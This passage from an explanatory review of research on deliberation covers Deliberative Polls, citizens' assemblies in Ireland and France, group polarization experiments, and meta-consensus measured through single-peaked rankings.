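| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

About 70% of the change on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80% of the changes on the economy and foreign policy. Only the small change on health care remained almost intact. When the researchers compared the deliberators with the controls over the same ten months, the long-term effect on policy attitudes seemed to disappear.

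The convergence faded too. Just after the weekend, people who had started with more conservative scores had become more liberal, and vice versa. By July both groups had moved much of the way back, and so had their feelings about the other party, which had warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale. In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a video for a general audience, the organisers acknowledge that participants "for the most part reverted back" to their old views.

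Fishkin replies that a consultation should record what people think while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter much if their views later change back. This is a good defence of using the poll to advise a government, but it gives no reason to expect one weekend of discussion to bring people's views closer together for long, especially if a presidential campaign follows.

One difference remained in October 2020, when 59.5% of the deliberators intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the controls. The deliberators had included slightly more Democrats and fewer Republicans from the start, a difference of about 8 points, but Biden's lead was 24 points larger among them than among the controls. The researchers think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, since participants also followed the campaign more closely and learned more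 about who controlled Congress. They did not ask the policy questions again in October, so we can't tell from the voting intentions whether people agreed more about policy.

### Later polls in the same series

A later national poll, held online, covered elections and democratic reform. According to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, an interview with the organisers, Republicans became more willing to restore voting rights to people with felony convictions, and Democrats became more willing to audit random samples of ballots, which Republicans had favoured. But the parties remained far apart on the Electoral College, the system of state electors that chooses the president. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, wasn't surprised, because the parties have opposing interests in it. Better arguments may do little to settle a dispute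 that is partly about which party wins.

A poll in Pennsylvania brought together 175 registered voters to consider 65 proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, the organisers' announcement, highlights a rise in support for visas for low-skilled workers from 25% to 50%. Support rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 30% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 39.

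With so few people from each party, the increase in the gap between them could be due to chance. The gap also grew only in percentage points. In odds, the parties came closer, because the odds that a Republican supported the visas more than quadrupled while the odds for a Democrat roughly tripled. On either measure, support doubled mainly because both parties moved in the same direction.

### The spread of opinion in 21 polls

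America in One Room was a single event, and its organisers analysed the proposals on which the parties were furthest apart. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most of the polls took place in the United States or Britain, and the rest in China, Australia, Bulgaria and the European Union. Each group discussed several issues, so the study covered 2,601 combinations of group and issue.

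For each combination, they put attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

change in spread = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

A positive result means the group members' views moved closer together. This happened in 59.5% of cases, but the average change was only 0.013. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 0.5, when half the group is at each end.

If a group's standard deviation starts at 0.25, a reduction of 0.013 lowers the variance by about 10%. Deliberation probably didn't cause all of this small reduction, and may have caused none of it. Luskin and colleagues compared each group's answers only with its own earlier answers, and in Meta's forums even the control participants' answers were closer together the second time they were surveyed.

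Individuals' answers changed much more than the spread did. People moved 0.203 on average, or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while group averages moved 0.092, or about 1 point. Many people must therefore have changed places, as in the example of Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva, while others moved in the same direction as their group.

Some of the individual movement is also likely to be survey error. If a person's opinion doesn't change at all, but each answer contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, then

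average distance between the two answers = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

An error of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale would be enough to produce an average movement of 2 points. The researchers usually combined several questions on each issue, which reduces such errors, so at least some of the movement was probably real.

Luskin and colleagues also tested whether discussion makes groups more extreme, which they call polarization. The group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale in 45.4% of cases and away from it in most of the others. Groups also didn't generally adopt the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. These results are good evidence that Deliberative Polls don't routinely push groups towards a uniform or extreme opinion, but they offer little support for the idea that deliberation generally brings people's views closer together.

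### Why deliberation might increase disagreement

Luskin and colleagues would not expect deliberation to bring people's attitudes closer together. They define a person's full-consideration attitude as the one she would hold with unlimited information and thought, and assume it would best fit her values and interests. Good deliberation should move people towards these attitudes, whether or not they end up agreeing more.

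Whether deliberation increases or reduces disagreement depends on what shaped people's opinions before they met. If Democrats and Republicans live in different neighbourhoods and follow different news, each may hear mostly one side of the argument and end up further from the other party than their values require. Deliberation should then bring them closer together. But ignorance and lack of interest can keep people's answers near the middle of the scale. Two neighbours who have never thought about a trade agreement may both choose the midpoint, even though they would disagree if they understood what the agreement did. In that case, deliberation should increase their disagreement.

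In the car-free city example, the same study could narrow or widen the disagreement between A and B, depending on what they believed beforehand. Good deliberation should likewise move people towards the amount of disagreement that their values imply, whether they started with more or less.

This theory could explain why the parties in Dallas came closer more often on highly polarized proposals than on the others. Luskin and colleagues think the two kinds of influence are generally about equally strong, so the spread should increase about as often as it decreases, which is roughly what they found.

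But the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude. A large drop in the spread across all 21 polls would have suggested conformity. A change close to zero fits the theory, but it could also occur if people just answered a little differently the second time. Researchers could test the theory more directly by predicting, before each poll, which disagreements come from one-sided information and which will appear only once people learn more.

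### Whether values moved

The questions in these polls mostly concern policies, not values. In Dallas, Democrats who turned against expensive proposals talked about the national debt, and some worried that a national minimum wage would ignore differences between regions. People can change their minds for such reasons without caring any less about low-paid workers. The discussions of immigration are harder to interpret. Many participants talked about their own undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and these stories could have changed other participants' beliefs about immigrants, their concern for them, or both.

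*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) reports on Europolis, a 2009 poll in which 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change through interpreters. Compared with 729 controls, the participants became more liberal on immigration, more concerned to fight climate change and more favourable to the EU. The controls answered the survey only in April and August, so these differences were still there about two months after the event.

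*The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change* uses the same poll to study how attitudes relate to predispositions, the more general leanings that shape how people respond to an issue. Smets and Isernia measured general prejudice against immigrants for immigration, how European people felt for the EU, and whether people placed themselves on the left or the right for climate change.

On immigration, attitudes matched predispositions more closely after deliberation. This could increase disagreement even while average opinion became more liberal. Suppose that

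opposition to immigration = a + b × prejudice

and that two people are 5 points apart in prejudice. If b is 0.4, their attitudes differ by 2 points. If deliberation raises b to 0.5, they differ by 2.5, although neither has become more or less prejudiced. If a falls by 1 at the same time, a person with a prejudice score below 10 becomes less opposed to immigration. Someone who looked only at the average would see opinion becoming more liberal and could miss the growing gap.

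Smets and Isernia found the opposite pattern on climate change and the EU, where predispositions and attitudes became less closely connected. They suggest that deliberation makes people's views more nuanced on technical questions but strengthens existing leanings on emotional ones. Because they studied only one emotional issue and two technical ones, this explanation is a guess worth testing. Their measures also mix values with factual beliefs. For example, the prejudice scale includes a question about whether immigration increases crime.

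Smets and Isernia treat predispositions as causes of people's attitudes. Luskin and Mohanty do the same in *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes*, where they relate attitudes in the Europolis poll to traditionalism, environmentalism and economic conservatism. This approach can show whether people apply their values differently after deliberation. To find out whether the values themselves converged, researchers would have to compare the spread of those values before and after the event, for both participants and controls.

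In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) examined whether opinions shift in a consistent direction during Deliberative Polls. They collected 65 survey statements on which opinion had shifted significantly in polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, and coded the values each expressed. Participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan views, which emphasise cooperation across borders, and towards more egalitarian and collectivist ones. Gastil and colleagues suggest that discussion among equals about the common good may encourage people to think in these terms.

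The shifts were strongest on statements of fact, such as claims about what a policy does, which is a reason to doubt that people's values had changed much. Gastil and colleagues took their sample from the organisers' website, which listed only the questions on which opinion had changed, so they couldn't tell how often deliberation left opinion unchanged. People whose opinions shift in the same direction also don't necessarily converge.

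America in One Room only partly fits the pattern. Participants became more favourable to immigrants and international agreements, as Gastil and colleagues would predict. But they moved to the right on the economy and rejected several plans to spend public money on increasing equality.

### What discussion adds to information

In a study published in 2010, Cynthia Farrar and her colleagues, including Fishkin, used an experiment inside a Deliberative Poll to try to separate the effects of information and discussion. Fishkin and colleagues cite this study and a 2020 study by Justin Sandefur and others as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all.

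This would mean that the larger changes in Deliberative Polls require discussion, but information could still matter. A person who expects to discuss a briefing may read it more carefully, and the other members of her group can only share what they have already learned. Information alone also had small but fairly reliable effects in the persuasion experiments, in which people usually read one-sided material. A balanced briefing may change the average less because its arguments move people in opposite directions.

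Fishkin and colleagues also justify including discussion on the grounds that information alone often backfires among partisans. Later experiments by Guess, Coppock, Wood and Porter found very little backfire, so this reason is much weaker.

If learning explained the changes, the people who learned most should generally have changed most. Sanders examined five possible explanations for the shifts in the Europolis poll: gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform within the small groups, the influence of experts and other speakers, and the kind of people who attended. None was satisfactory. Smets and Isernia likewise found that knowledge had a negligible effect on attitudes. The knowledge questions may not have measured the relevant learning, since someone can name the EU's institutions without having heard a good argument about immigration.

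### Who attends, who writes the briefing and who studies the results

For the Europolis poll, the organisers invited 600 people at random from a sample of 3,000, and 348 came. Sanders could adjust for differences in age or opinion between those who came and those who didn't, but not for any greater willingness among those who came to change their minds, because the survey didn't measure it. In America in One Room, the deliberators were better educated than the controls and, at the start, slightly more liberal. According to Luskin and colleagues, people with little interest in the subject are especially likely to miss such events, even though organisers pay participants and cover their travel. If these people would have changed their minds less, the polls overstate how much deliberation would change the public's views.

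The briefing could bias participants because the organisers choose the arguments and experts. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Gastil and colleagues quote, suspected deliberative democrats of "a power grab by the articulate class". In Dallas, experts with opposing views checked the materials, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But participants may not notice a bias, particularly if the briefing leaves out an argument they have never heard. Organisers could test for this by having rival teams write separate briefings, randomly assigning one to each group and comparing the results.

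Many of the studies also come from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin holds the trademark on the name "Deliberative Poll" and co-wrote both papers on America in One Room and the analysis of 21 polls. The raw data were not public when Gastil and colleagues did their research. The organisers' publicity can also be careless. In the Stanford CDDRL interview about the democratic-reform poll, one organiser says 54% of participants were satisfied with American democracy after the event, and another says 45%.

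The research papers deserve more trust than the publicity because they include control groups in several cases, report proposals on which the parties did not come closer, and describe how the changes in Dallas faded. The published party averages don't show whether individual Democrats and Republicans came closer to members of their own party as well as to the other party, but an independent team with access to all the answers could now check this.

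## Citizens' assemblies and groups that must decide together

Members of a citizens' assembly have to produce joint recommendations, whereas participants in a Deliberative Poll never have to settle anything together. Organisers choose both groups at random. Assembly members usually meet over several weekends, often for months. They hear experts and campaigners, argue over the wording of proposals, and vote.

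An assembly can agree on a recommendation without anyone's values changing. In the car-free city example, A and B still disagreed after a study gave them the same factual beliefs. Suppose they sit in an assembly where someone proposes closing the centre only on Sundays, and both think this would bring a benefit of 4 at a cost of 1. A's score is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 and B's is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so both vote in favour, even though A's weight on clean air is still 0.7 and B's is still 0.3. Assembly members have months to look for such a compromise, while participants in a Deliberative Poll only rate proposals the organisers wrote beforehand.

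### Ireland on marriage and abortion

The best-known assemblies on moral questions took place in Ireland. The Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 brought together 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members voted to recommend same-sex marriage. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved it in a referendum, on a turnout of 60.5%, according to Good Authority's *Young people voted in droves for marriage equality in Ireland*.

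The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 had no politicians as members. A market research company recruited 99 citizens at random, and Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy chaired the meetings. Its first subject was the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 clause in the Irish constitution that gave a foetus the same right to life as its mother. Members discussed it on five weekends between late 2016 and spring 2017. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports that they heard from 40 experts in medicine, law and ethics, six women affected by the amendment, and 17 lobby groups. They questioned speakers, talked in small groups with facilitators, and had time to reflect alone. Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* reports that 88 members voted on the final proposals in a secret ballot.

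In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 87.3% of the members who voted rejected the Eighth Amendment, and 64% favoured allowing abortion "without restriction as to reason". In the May 2018 referendum, 66% of voters approved repealing the amendment, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026).

The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66% come from votes on different questions. The referendum asked voters whether to remove the clause and let parliament legislate, which is closer to the question on which the assembly reached 87.3%. On that question, members were about 21 points more in favour than the public was a year later. Members largely agreed that the existing law was wrong (87.3%, a variance of 0.11), but they were still divided over what should replace it (64%, a variance of 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25).

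### Whether the members' values moved

Votes at the end of an assembly can't show how much anyone's views changed. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, who studied the abortion assembly, found that many members already favoured a more liberal law when they arrived, although a fair number were undecided. The assembly then became more liberal overall. The organisers limited the questions that researchers could ask, so there is less evidence about members' opinions than in most Deliberative Polls. There was also no control group, and Irish opinion on abortion was changing at the time.

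Members mostly mention facts in their explanations. In The Irish Times' *Why did Citizens' Assembly take liberal view on abortion?*, Louise Caldwell said it became clear that "we already have abortion in Ireland", but only for women with the means to travel to Britain. Someone who comes to believe that a ban mainly moves abortions abroad has less reason to support it, however much she values the life of a foetus. David Keogh, a lorry driver, made the same point but also asked why women should be treated as second-class citizens, which expresses a moral judgment. Caldwell thought the women's personal stories may also have influenced members. Like the stories about immigrants in Dallas, these could have changed beliefs, values or both.

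France's citizens' convention on the end of life is a clearer case of people agreeing on a text while disagreeing on the main question. Its 184 randomly chosen members met on nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. About three-quarters voted to allow some form of assisted dying. More than nine in ten then accepted the final report as an account of their work. The report explained both the majority's and the minority's reasons.

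### When everyone in the room already agrees

The organisers of an assembly try to include people who disagree. Discussion among like-minded people may have a very different effect. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 Colorado citizens in like-minded groups. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative.

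Social psychologists call this group polarization. After discussion, a group's average opinion lies further towards the extreme it already favoured. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, considers the pattern so regular that he calls it a "law of group polarization". A group can polarize even as disagreement among its members falls. This happened in Colorado, where Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even people's anonymous opinions became both more extreme and more like those of others in their group.

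People can therefore converge within every group while the population as a whole becomes more divided. Suppose two towns of equal size have average opinions of 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the variance within each town is 2.25. The formula from the previous section gives an overall variance of 2.25 + (4 / 2)² = 6.25. After discussion, the averages are 2 and 8, and the variance within each town has dropped to 1, so the overall variance is now 1 + (6 / 2)² = 10. An observer in either town would report growing agreement, even though the overall variance has risen by 60%.

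Psychologists offer two main explanations for the move to extremes. One is that like-minded people hear a one-sided set of arguments. Suppose six people each know two arguments for a policy and one against, and none of the arguments overlap. Once they have shared everything, each knows twelve for and six against, so the margin in favor has grown from one to six. This can happen even if every argument is sound and every listener responds sensibly.

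The other explanation is social comparison. Someone who rates civil unions 7 out of 10 may think of herself as a strong supporter, then discover that most of the group chose 8. If she wants the others to see her as a good member of the group, she may move to 8 or 9, even without hearing a new argument. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary discussion, because people usually reveal their positions while giving their reasons.

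### Like-minded groups with a moderator

The Colorado groups were like-minded, but they also lacked much of what assembly organisers provide. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) tested whether moderators, rules and balanced information would stop like-minded groups from becoming more extreme.

The researchers surveyed people around Turku, in Finland, and used 14 questions to score each person's opinion of immigration from 0 (against) to 14 (in favour). They left out people near the middle. In the spring of 2012, 207 of the rest came for a day of discussion, 86 of them sceptical of immigration and 121 supportive. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either a like-minded group or a mixed one with four people from each side. Everyone heard a short factual briefing and received written rules about giving reasons and respecting other views.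 Groups of about eight then talked for about four hours, including lunch, with a trained moderator. A control group of 369 people only answered surveys.

The last column below shows how far each group moved compared with controls from the same camp.

| Participants | Before | After | Three weeks later | Change compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 | +0.2 |
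| Sceptics, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 | +1.3 |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 | +0.8 |
| Supporters, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 | +0.5 |
| Sceptics, controls | 4.21 | 4.70 | | |
| Supporters, controls | 10.06 | 9.55 | | |

Immigration sceptics who talked only to other sceptics became more favourable to immigration, the opposite of what the law of group polarization predicts. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the rules of deliberation limit the move to extremes.

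The result is less encouraging when compared with the control group, where the gap between sceptics and supporters fell by 1.0 point without any discussion. The gap fell by 1.8 points in the mixed groups and by 0.4 in the like-minded ones, so mixed discussion narrowed it by 0.8 points more than no discussion, and like-minded discussion by 0.6 points less. Most of the difference between the like-minded groups and the control group came from supporters, who became slightly more favourable in the like-minded groups but moved towards the middle in the control group.

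Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys made the controls think about immigration. Regression to the mean probably also contributed, because the researchers selected people for their strong answers to the first survey. The controls are also an imperfect comparison. Only 207 of the 366 people invited to the discussions came, and the sceptics who stayed away were more strongly opposed to immigration than those who attended.

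Compared with the controls, all four groups moved in favour of immigration. By the follow-up survey, 34 of the 86 sceptics had crossed the midpoint, but none of the supporters had crossed in the other direction. The briefing may have unintentionally favoured one side, or the supporters may have had better arguments. Participants' correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, but those who learned more did not change their attitudes more. Sceptics who had an immigrant in their small group moved about 0.8 points further.

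Discussion sometimes makes people less welcoming. In an experiment with almost 300 German citizens, a short online deliberation about political rights for foreigners made people more sceptical of those rights, especially those who already had negative views. It is also hard to predict who will move which way. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found that Finnish participants who became more extreme had much the same social background, thinking habits and emotional profile as those who became more moderate.

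### Three thousand people at random tables

Researchers tested the law of group polarization at a much larger American event. On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people to town halls in 19 cities to discuss how to reduce the federal budget deficit. Organisers assigned them at random to tables of about ten, each with a moderator, so some tables were by chance more liberal and others more conservative. Researchers asked participants about six proposals, such as taxing the rich or cutting defence, before and after the discussion, and used the answers to place each person on a left–right scale.

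If the law holds, conservatives at a very conservative table should move right more than others at the table. The researchers found no such difference. People at more conservative tables tended to move right, whether they had started as liberals, moderates or conservatives, and people at more liberal tables tended to move left. The same pattern appeared in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

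This is good evidence that well-run discussion among people with different views doesn't generally turn partisans into extremists, and Luskin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Deliberative Polls. It is weaker evidence about groups in which everybody agrees, because few tables were like that. People's final opinions also depended partly on where they happened to sit. If discussion led everyone to the best-supported view, seating should have mattered less.

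People who found their discussion informative were more likely to accept proposals that their own side usually dislikes. Liberals in this group moved towards spending cuts, and conservatives towards taxing the rich. But both had come to a meeting about reducing the deficit, so they may have agreed to these measures because they had accepted that goal, without changing how much they valued public services or low taxes.

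Meeting opponents can also make people more determined. In a Polish study, 182 people joined moderated discussions about the rights of sexual minorities. Among those with extreme opinions, people who noticed more disagreement were more likely to see the issue as a cause to fight for together, and then to plan political action. The researcher did not randomly vary how much disagreement people noticed, so committed activists may have been quicker to notice it. Participants didn't have to reach a decision, because the researcher thought asking for one would put artificial pressure on them. The study therefore can't show whether having to decide together would have made them more willing to compromise.

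### Which conditions matter

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies of group discussion, from short classroom exercises to assemblies lasting several weekends. Of the 67 studies that found an effect, 29 reported that discussion increased polarization and 31 reported a decrease. The results varied with the design of the discussion.

| Type of discussion | Studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
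|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

Discussion was also more likely to improve feelings between opposing groups than to bring their opinions together. Polarization fell in 54% of the studies that examined feelings and in 34% of those that examined opinions.

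These percentages don't show how much each condition matters by itself. Political scientists tend to study mixed groups with facilitators and briefings, while social psychologists more often study short, unmoderated discussions. A facilitator may seem to reduce polarization partly because the groups that have one are usually mixed. The reviewers add that facilitators may reveal what the researchers hope to find, and that journals may prefer results that fit what their field expects. Most of the studies measured only immediate effects.

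Counting studies also mixes two meanings of polarization. About half of the studies of ideas looked for a group moving together towards one extreme, and most of the others looked for people moving apart into opposing camps. The first kind would count a group as polarized if its members all moved from around 7 to around 9, even if they agreed more than before. So the even split between 29 and 31 studies does not show how often discussion increases disagreement.

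Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of having to decide. *Deliberation and Polarization*, an experiment with almost the same title as the review, varied whether groups had to agree. In like-minded or mixed groups, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some groups had to agree unanimously, while others used the median, the middle of the members' proposals. If three members want to donate 0, 4 and 10 euros, the median rule produces 4 euros without anyone compromising, and the most generous member gains nothing by asking for 20. Under unanimity, any of the three can block a decision, so they have to bargain. Deliberation moved the allocations towards standards of fairness, even in like-minded groups. But a group's allocation, like an assembly's recommendation, doesn't show how much each member cares about refugees.

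### People who only read the report

An assembly has about a hundred members, so it can bring a country's values closer together only by influencing people who were not there. People who read its recommendations get information and perhaps some arguments, but they don't discuss the issue with opponents. The persuasion experiments suggest that reading the recommendations might raise support by around five percentage points. If half of all voters read them, overall support would rise by 2.5 points. Same-sex marriage won in Ireland by a much larger margin than that. Even if support did rise, the two sides would be no closer together if both had moved equally in the same direction.

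The effect could be larger if people trust an assembly more than politicians or experts, since its members are ordinary citizens with no election to win. Researchers have seldom tested this. Few of the studies that Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed examined people who watched others deliberate or saw a discussion online. Researchers could test it directly by sending an assembly's report to randomly chosen households and later comparing the spread of their opinions with that of households that did not receive it.

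The Irish referendums give little sign that the assemblies changed the public's values. Before the Constitutional Convention reported on marriage, the Irish Times article *Same-sex marriage* described public opinion as ahead of the politicians. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015), which used a survey taken after the vote, found that social attitudes and political knowledge affected the vote much as they do in other referendums, and that the generations differed strongly. On the day of the marriage referendum, about 73% of voters also rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the same Convention had recommended. Irish voters evidently didn't adopt a position just because an assembly had endorsed it.

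The assemblies may have mattered more to politicians, who decide whether to hold a referendum and had avoided both subjects for years. The Irish Times' *The Citizens' Assembly* describes the abortion assembly as the first sign that the public was far more liberal than people had assumed. An assembly can change a country's law by revealing existing agreement, even if it changes few minds outside the assembly.

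## Agreement about what is at stake, without agreement on the answer

In the French convention on the end of life, members who disagreed about assisted dying still accepted a report that explained both sides' reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this kind of agreement meta-consensus, in which people agree on which values, beliefs or options deserve consideration but not on which should win. They expect it to be easier to reach than agreement on the answer, because people have to give up less.

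### Agreeing on values, beliefs and options

People have a normative meta-consensus if they recognise one another's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. The hardest case that Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, where a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians insisted that it was a moral one. After many meetings, they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". Both sides then accepted a set of measures that included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. Their values had not converged,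 and when the conversation later turned to whether being gay was a choice, it became so heated that the mediator suggested everyone go home.

An epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that disputed beliefs are credible and relevant. Suppose people who live near a polluted site are convinced that it has made them ill, but officials cite epidemiological studies that find no clear effect. The two sides reach an epistemic meta-consensus if each accepts that the other has reasonable grounds for its belief. They can then discuss precautions instead of ridiculing each other's evidence.

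A preference meta-consensus is agreement about which options are worth considering or how they relate to one another. The members of a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, for example, concluded that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it in any form. People might also agree on how to arrange five plans for the road from the most vehicle access to the least.

Meta-consensus can also do harm, depending on what it includes. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that it could have weakened the campaign against racial discrimination if activists had accepted racist values as legitimate.

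### Majorities that run in a circle

Agreement on how the options relate to one another can make majority voting more reliable. Suppose three people rank three options, A, B and C, from best to worst.

| Voter | Ranking at first | Ranking later |
|---|---|---|
| Finn | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Gita | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Hugo | C, A, B | C, B, A |

At first, Finn and Hugo prefer A to B, Finn and Gita prefer B to C, and Gita and Hugo prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. A chair who wants A can hold a vote between B and C, which B wins, and then a vote between A and B, which A wins.

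Hugo then changes his second choice from A to B, and everyone's first choice stays the same. Now B beats A with the votes of Gita and Hugo, and it beats C with the votes of Finn and Gita. An option that beats every rival in a one-on-one vote is called a Condorcet winner, and it wins whatever the order of voting if people vote by their rankings.

The cycle has disappeared because all three rankings now fit the line A–B–C. Each person has a favourite on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Rankings that fit one line in this way are called single-peaked. Hugo's original ranking didn't fit because his favourite was C, at one end, but he put A, at the other end, above B in the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked rankings rule out cycles. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who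 is in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line.

In a large group, some people will almost always fail to fit. Researchers therefore measure how close the group comes, which they call preference structuration or proximity to single-peakedness:

proximity = people in the largest group whose rankings fit one line / all people

In the example, proximity rises from 2/3, the lowest possible score with three options and no ties, to 1. A ranking fits a line of three options unless it puts the middle one last. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, so placing that option in the middle makes at least two thirds of the rankings fit. The minimum falls to 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five, so scores for different numbers of options aren't directly comparable.

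### Thirteen issues in nine polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether Deliberative Polls raise this score. It used nine polls, covering 13 issues in total, in which participants had ranked at least three options before and after the event. Six were for electricity companies in Texas, and the others concerned the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut.

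Proximity rose on 11 of the 13 issues, and by an average of 0.10 across all 13. List and colleagues had predicted that it would rise less on prominent issues, which people had already discussed in daily life. The table's last two columns compare people who did well on a factual test after the event with those who did badly, leaving out three Texas polls that had too few factual questions.

| Prominence of the issue | Proximity before | Proximity after | Change, more knowledgeable | Change, less knowledgeable |
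|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues) | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (3 issues) | 0.751 | 0.745 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The pattern fits the prediction, even after a rough adjustment for the number of options. On all ten issues with a factual test, proximity rose more among people who ended up knowing more. List and colleagues take this as evidence that learning contributed and that participants weren't merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked. But people who did well on a test at the end of the weekend may have been better informed or more able at the start.

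List and colleagues also checked whether proximity rose because more people came to favour the same option, since a unanimous group always fits a line. They measured agreement on first choices by squaring the share of people who favoured each option and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. Agreement fell on nine of the 13 issues, and it tended to fall more where proximity rose more (a correlation of −0.31).

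The clearest case is the question of whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue from new businesses. The options were full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and a state requirement, which have a natural order. Proximity rose from 0.52 to 0.80, the largest increase, while agreement on first choices barely changed (0.32 to 0.31). People still wanted different amounts of sharing, but many more ranked the options as if the amount of sharing were what mattered.

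Part of the average increase came from more people naming a favourite. Before three of the Texas polls, about a third of participants named no single favourite among the electricity policies, but afterwards nearly everyone named one. Someone without a favourite can't, by definition, fit a line. Among people who named one, the share who fitted fell slightly in all three polls, from 63% to 58% in one of them. Leaving out people without a favourite shrinks the average increase on the ten less prominent issues from 13 percentage points to about 6. On revenue sharing, however, the share who fitted still rises from 57% to 82%.

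Answering the questionnaire twice could also, by itself, make people's rankings more orderly. An experiment inside the New Haven poll helps to rule this out. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue sharing first, and surveyed everyone again between the two discussions. On revenue sharing, proximity rose largely or entirely in the period when each group discussed it. On the airport, which local people had argued about for years, proximity rose little.

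Rankings can also fit a line because of a skilful campaign. In the Australian poll, proximity was already 0.83 before deliberation. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president had together persuaded voters to see the proposed model, with a president appointed by parliament, as a "politician's republic". Voters would then have ranked the options by how elitist they seemed. After deliberation, the line that fitted most people had the parliamentary model between a directly elected president and the Queen. Proximity fell to 0.78, although many participants arguably understood the choice better.

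### When discussion creates a cycle

Deliberation doesn't always make majorities more coherent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after learning those of others. Rankings usually moved closer to a single-plateaued pattern, which is like a single-peaked one but allows ties for first place. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences, whether or not the members had reached a meta-consensus.

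Finn, Gita and Hugo can illustrate how stubbornness might do this, although the simulations are more complicated. Suppose they begin with the later rankings in the table, so that B wins. Finn's arguments impress Hugo, who wants to move towards Finn's ranking of A, B, C but refuses to give up C as his favourite. He can only move A above B, which makes his ranking C, A, B. The cycle then returns, and the group can no longer make a stable choice even though Hugo has moved towards Finn.

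In the master's thesis *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) replicated some of these simulations and objected that they don't represent meta-consensus at all. In Sahrani's own model, people also revise their beliefs about where each candidate stands on the issues, and discussion that leads to a shared understanding reduces cycles. A version calibrated with data from America in One Room matched the real changes of opinion better when people's influence depended on ego than when it depended on knowledge, so the best-informed participants may not have been the most persuasive.

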